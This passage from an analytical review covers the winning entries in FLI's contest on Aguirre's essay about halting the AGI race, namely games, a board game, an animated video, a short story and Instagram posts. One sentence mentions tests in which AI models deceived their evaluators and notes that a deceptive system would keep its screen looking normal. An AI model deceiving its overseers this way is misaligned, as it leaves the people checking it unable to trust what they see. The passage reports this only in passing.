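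Shapiro also makes the head of the lab the hero. Aguirre wants governments to restrain AI companies because he doesn't expect well-meaning executives to hold out against competition for long. But a player who wins sees a careful lab survive the race and hand out wonderful inventions, which is close to the story AI companies tell about themselves. Shapiro probably didn't intend this, and it is hard to avoid in a game where the player runs a company and has to be able to win.

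The misbehaving interface has a similar problem, because it warns the player. Aguirre cites tests in which AI models deceived the people checking them, and a system good at deception would leave the screen looking normal.

Shapiro wrote that the game is "not a simulation" and that he had made tradeoffs for fun, though he tried to stay faithful to "the spirit of reality". He considers the game optimistic, since players can create "amazing gifts for humanity". But he didn't want them to win merely because they were the good guys, as characters in fiction often do.

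### A policy czar and a board game

In Radina Kraeva's *The Alignment Game: Can You Keep the Future Human?*, the player is instead an "AI Policy Czar" in 2025 and 2026 who makes seven decisions on compute limits, AI autonomy, liability and global collaboration. Each decision changes the risk from AGI, public trust and international cooperation, and the story leads to one of six endings.

Of the three games, this one seems closest to the essay's policy proposals. Compute limits and liability come directly from the four measures, and the decisions on autonomy at least touch on the risk tiers. Tracking public trust makes sense because a czar who loses the public's support would struggle to keep an expensive cap in place. The title is a little misleading, because alignment usually means shaping an AI's goals, and this game is mostly about whether governments keep AI under control.

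Even if each decision had only two options, there would be 128 ways through the game but only six endings. Many different sets of policies must therefore lead to the same ending, and a player would have to replay the game several times to learn which decisions mattered.

The player also seems to have an easier job than a real czar, who would spend much of their time persuading people. In the newsletter announcing the prize, FLI criticized a new White House order telling federal agencies to discourage "burdensome" state AI laws. FLI's head of US policy said the order was led by David Sacks, the White House AI czar at the time.

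*The AI After Tomorrow*, by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, is a cooperative board game for two. It could enter a contest for digital media because it is "print-and-play", meaning that players print it themselves. The players try to discover four Solutions for containing an AGI before six Consequences occur. FLI's description doesn't list the Solutions, but since there are four, they are probably the four measures.

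The players win or lose together, which fits Aguirre's claim that nobody gains by winning the race to AGI. But the cooperative format also removes the race, because neither player can get ahead of the other. Neither has a reason to cheat, so the game leaves out Aguirre's hardest problem, which is what to do about people who cheat.

Malfa and Tognozzi also change the starting point. Aguirre advises against building AGI, but their players have to contain one that is already on the rise. The players must find the Solutions themselves, while Aguirre thinks he has already found them and needs governments to adopt them.

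### Can a game teach a risk?

Games won three of the five prizes, but FLI didn't say why. It also didn't say how many of the roughly 300 submissions were games, so the result could reflect a strong preference for them or almost none. The judges were at least open to games, since *The Choice Before Us* comes close to the tycoon-style game that FLI suggested in the *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* brief.

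The essay also suits games. Much of Aguirre's argument is about people who do things they would rather not do because a competitor will if they don't. A game can put players under that pressure instead of only describing it, as a video would.

Small browser games have also become much easier to make. The maker of *AI Governance Strategy Builder*, a game with no apparent link to the contest, seems to have had an AI write the first version, then spent a few hours polishing and debugging it. FLI didn't publish the winners' AI-use scores in its newsletter, so it's unclear whether any of the winners worked this way.

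Shapiro's reason for making a game was that "sometimes a game gets through where an essay wouldn't." That may well be true, but a game can get through to people without giving them good reasons to believe what it shows.

In *The Choice Before Us*, reckless building ends in disaster because Shapiro wrote the rules that way. Someone who loses like this learns what Shapiro thinks would happen but gets no new evidence that it would. Another designer could write a game in which the reckless lab cures cancer and nothing goes wrong.

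A game can show more about incentives, because its maker doesn't control what the player chooses. A player who knows that safety work matters, but skips it when a rival gets close, has learned something about how competition affects people. The LessWrong player who collected autonomy, generality and intelligence as upgrades had a milder version of this experience. This is thin evidence about real companies, since people playing a browser game don't risk their jobs or money. It also depends on a rule that takes resources away from the slower lab. A skeptic could fairly question that rule, since plenty of technology companies have done well by arriving second.

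*AI Governance Strategy Builder* deals with this more openly. The player chooses a worldview, which also sets the difficulty, then picks a strategy, institutions, legal mechanisms and technical controls. The program plays out the plan many times with random variation, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, and gives an outcome for humanity. The maker's demonstration policies had a 0% chance of success in "Yudkowsky World", apparently named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

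We can learn almost nothing about the policies from that figure, because the player has already chosen the gloomiest assumptions. But the player knows this, and can run the same policies again under another worldview. Shapiro doesn't mention a setting like this. If players could change how often a cheating rival is caught, they would see how much the happy ending depends on good enforcement.

Letting people play the rivals also makes a game less predictable. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which people use cards and dice to act out the future of AI. A group of academics has been developing it since 2019. Axios reported that the sessions supported a growing worry that runaway competition will push companies to adopt unsafe technology.

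A race is more interesting when several people choose it than when a program races because its author programmed it to. But the academics still wrote the rules, and people who spend an afternoon playing out the future of AI may already expect the worst. A session takes three to five hours, and the makers find the board version more instructive than the online one. FLI's 20-minute limit ruled out a game that long. *The AI After Tomorrow* at least keeps two people talking across a table, and they could argue about whether the rules are realistic while they play.

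### The video and the short story

*Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, by Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder, seems to be the most direct retelling among the grand prize winners. The 3D animation walks viewers through the AGI race and a safer alternative, covers the four measures, and explains how viewers can help. FLI had suggested an animated explainer in the contest brief.

The title is better than FLI's own video title, *We Can't Stop AI*, because it is a question many people already have and doesn't seem to concede the argument. But it narrows the subject. Aguirre worries about extinction and also about a world where people survive but machines do their jobs and make their decisions. Someone who clicks on a video about the destruction of humanity may not expect to hear about the second. FLI doesn't say how much of the video is about Tool AI, which a frightened viewer would probably most want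 to hear about.

Vaibhav Jain's short story, *The Button*, is about an alignment researcher at a fictional leading AI lab. She is helping her company reach AGI first, and she is terrified that it will succeed. FLI introduces the story with the question "What if the people building AGI don't want to build it?"

Jain takes up one of the essay's ideas, the race, and judging from FLI's description, he leaves out the policies. That is a reasonable choice for a story of at most 3,500 words, since explaining compute caps would take a lot of room. Readers who hear that AI is dangerous often wonder why anyone would build it. Aguirre's explanation is money and competition, and Jain can show how someone might keep going to work despite her fears.

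FLI calls this "the most overlooked perspective in the AI safety conversation". That is an exaggeration, since the same newsletter promoted an interview with Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, about how the AI race undermines safety. But Adler had left, and researchers still at these companies usually have less freedom to speak. Fiction can fill some of that gap, but a story about a frightened researcher doesn't show how many real researchers feel the same way.

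### Other entries

FLI's newsletter links to a separate list of the ten runners-up and nine special prize winners but doesn't name them. Without the names on that list, it's unclear which formats or themes did well below the top five. Only one of the nineteen can be confirmed here, from its maker's own page.

*Popping the AI barrier* is a series of four Instagram carousels (posts that people swipe through) by the user "cureadosities". It won a special prize. The chapter titles play on pop songs, so Billie Eilish's "What Was I Made For?" becomes "What was AI made for?" and Taylor Swift's "All Too Well" becomes "AI too well". The first chapter is about what people were trying to create before AI was in the headlines. The later ones cover the rush into AI, how ethics failed to keep up with progress, and the warnings people missed. The last slide has questions for readers to answer.

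The maker wanted to reach young people, especially women, who get much of their information by scrolling and seldom read long essays. FLI's podcasts and newsletter probably didn't reach this audience very well. A few slides have no room for the details of the four measures, but the maker seems to have aimed for casual conversation about AI, which is a more realistic goal for an Instagram post than explaining liability law.

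*Paper Clip Apocalypse* likely won a prize too, though this is unconfirmed. Its musicians received marketing money that looks like one of the grants FLI had planned for prize-winning entries.

Kayode Adekoya entered *When the Machines Remembered Us* in the contest but doesn't mention a prize in his Effective Altruism Forum post about it. In his published outline, the economist Oluwatosin Olusegun tells her students in 2050 about the "Human Alignment Decade" of the 2030s. Countries sign ethics agreements, schools teach digital empathy, and a Human Purpose Index measures well-being beyond GDP. In 2040 a global AI called Athena begins to reason about human ethics, and it recites an African lullaby to comfort a grieving community during a climate crisis. In the end, 160 nations sign a Covenant of Coexistence, and citizens contribute stories and values every year to retrain the AI systems.

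Adekoya uses the essay's title as the name of the movement that saves the world, but his solution is quite different from Aguirre's. Adekoya's outline has no compute caps and no ban on superintelligence. People build a very powerful general system, and things go well because they trained it on moral dialogues and it learned to care about human stories. Aguirre argues that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that even a well-behaved one could leave them with little control.

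Unlike the other known entries, his story includes an early AI model that learns from African proverbs and oral wisdom, which changes the global debate about whose values AI should have. Aguirre can mostly avoid that debate because he proposes not to build AGI, but anyone who hopes to build it safely one day will have to face that question.

### The audience

No view counts, play counts or press reviews have come to light for any of the grand prize winners. Some may exist, since the works were on their makers' own channels. FLI's deadline left the works little time to gather an audience before the announcement. FLI gave no audience figures when it presented the winners in the "Heads Up" section of its newsletter, after the three main items, which covered its AI Safety Index, the White House order and New York's new AI safety law. The newsletter's subscribers already followed FLI's work.

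The only detailed reactions are the comments on Shapiro's LessWrong post. He had hoped that readers would share the game with friends or family who had heard of alignment but didn't see why it mattered. The commenters were LessWrong readers who already knew *Universal Paperclips*. One had already been thinking that somebody should make a more realistic version of that game, set in today's world.

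Even that commenter expected to be confused at first. They wrote that *Universal Paperclips* can be confusing too, but it has one central task, producing paperclips, and they weren't sure what the equivalent would be in a game about AI labs. Someone who has never heard of Tool AI would probably find this harder. The commenter also disliked that the text appeared slowly across the screen, which kept fast readers from finishing a line. Shapiro thanked them for the feedback, which covered roughly the first minute of play.

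Adekoya's post on the Effective Altruism Forum had no comments, but he also planned to reach readers through Substack, Facebook and an online discussion. His main audience was young professionals, students, researchers and policymakers in Africa, especially Nigeria. He planned to spend $150 of a $500 grant from FLI on promoting posts, $100 on artwork, $100 on an audio version, and the rest on the discussion and outreach.
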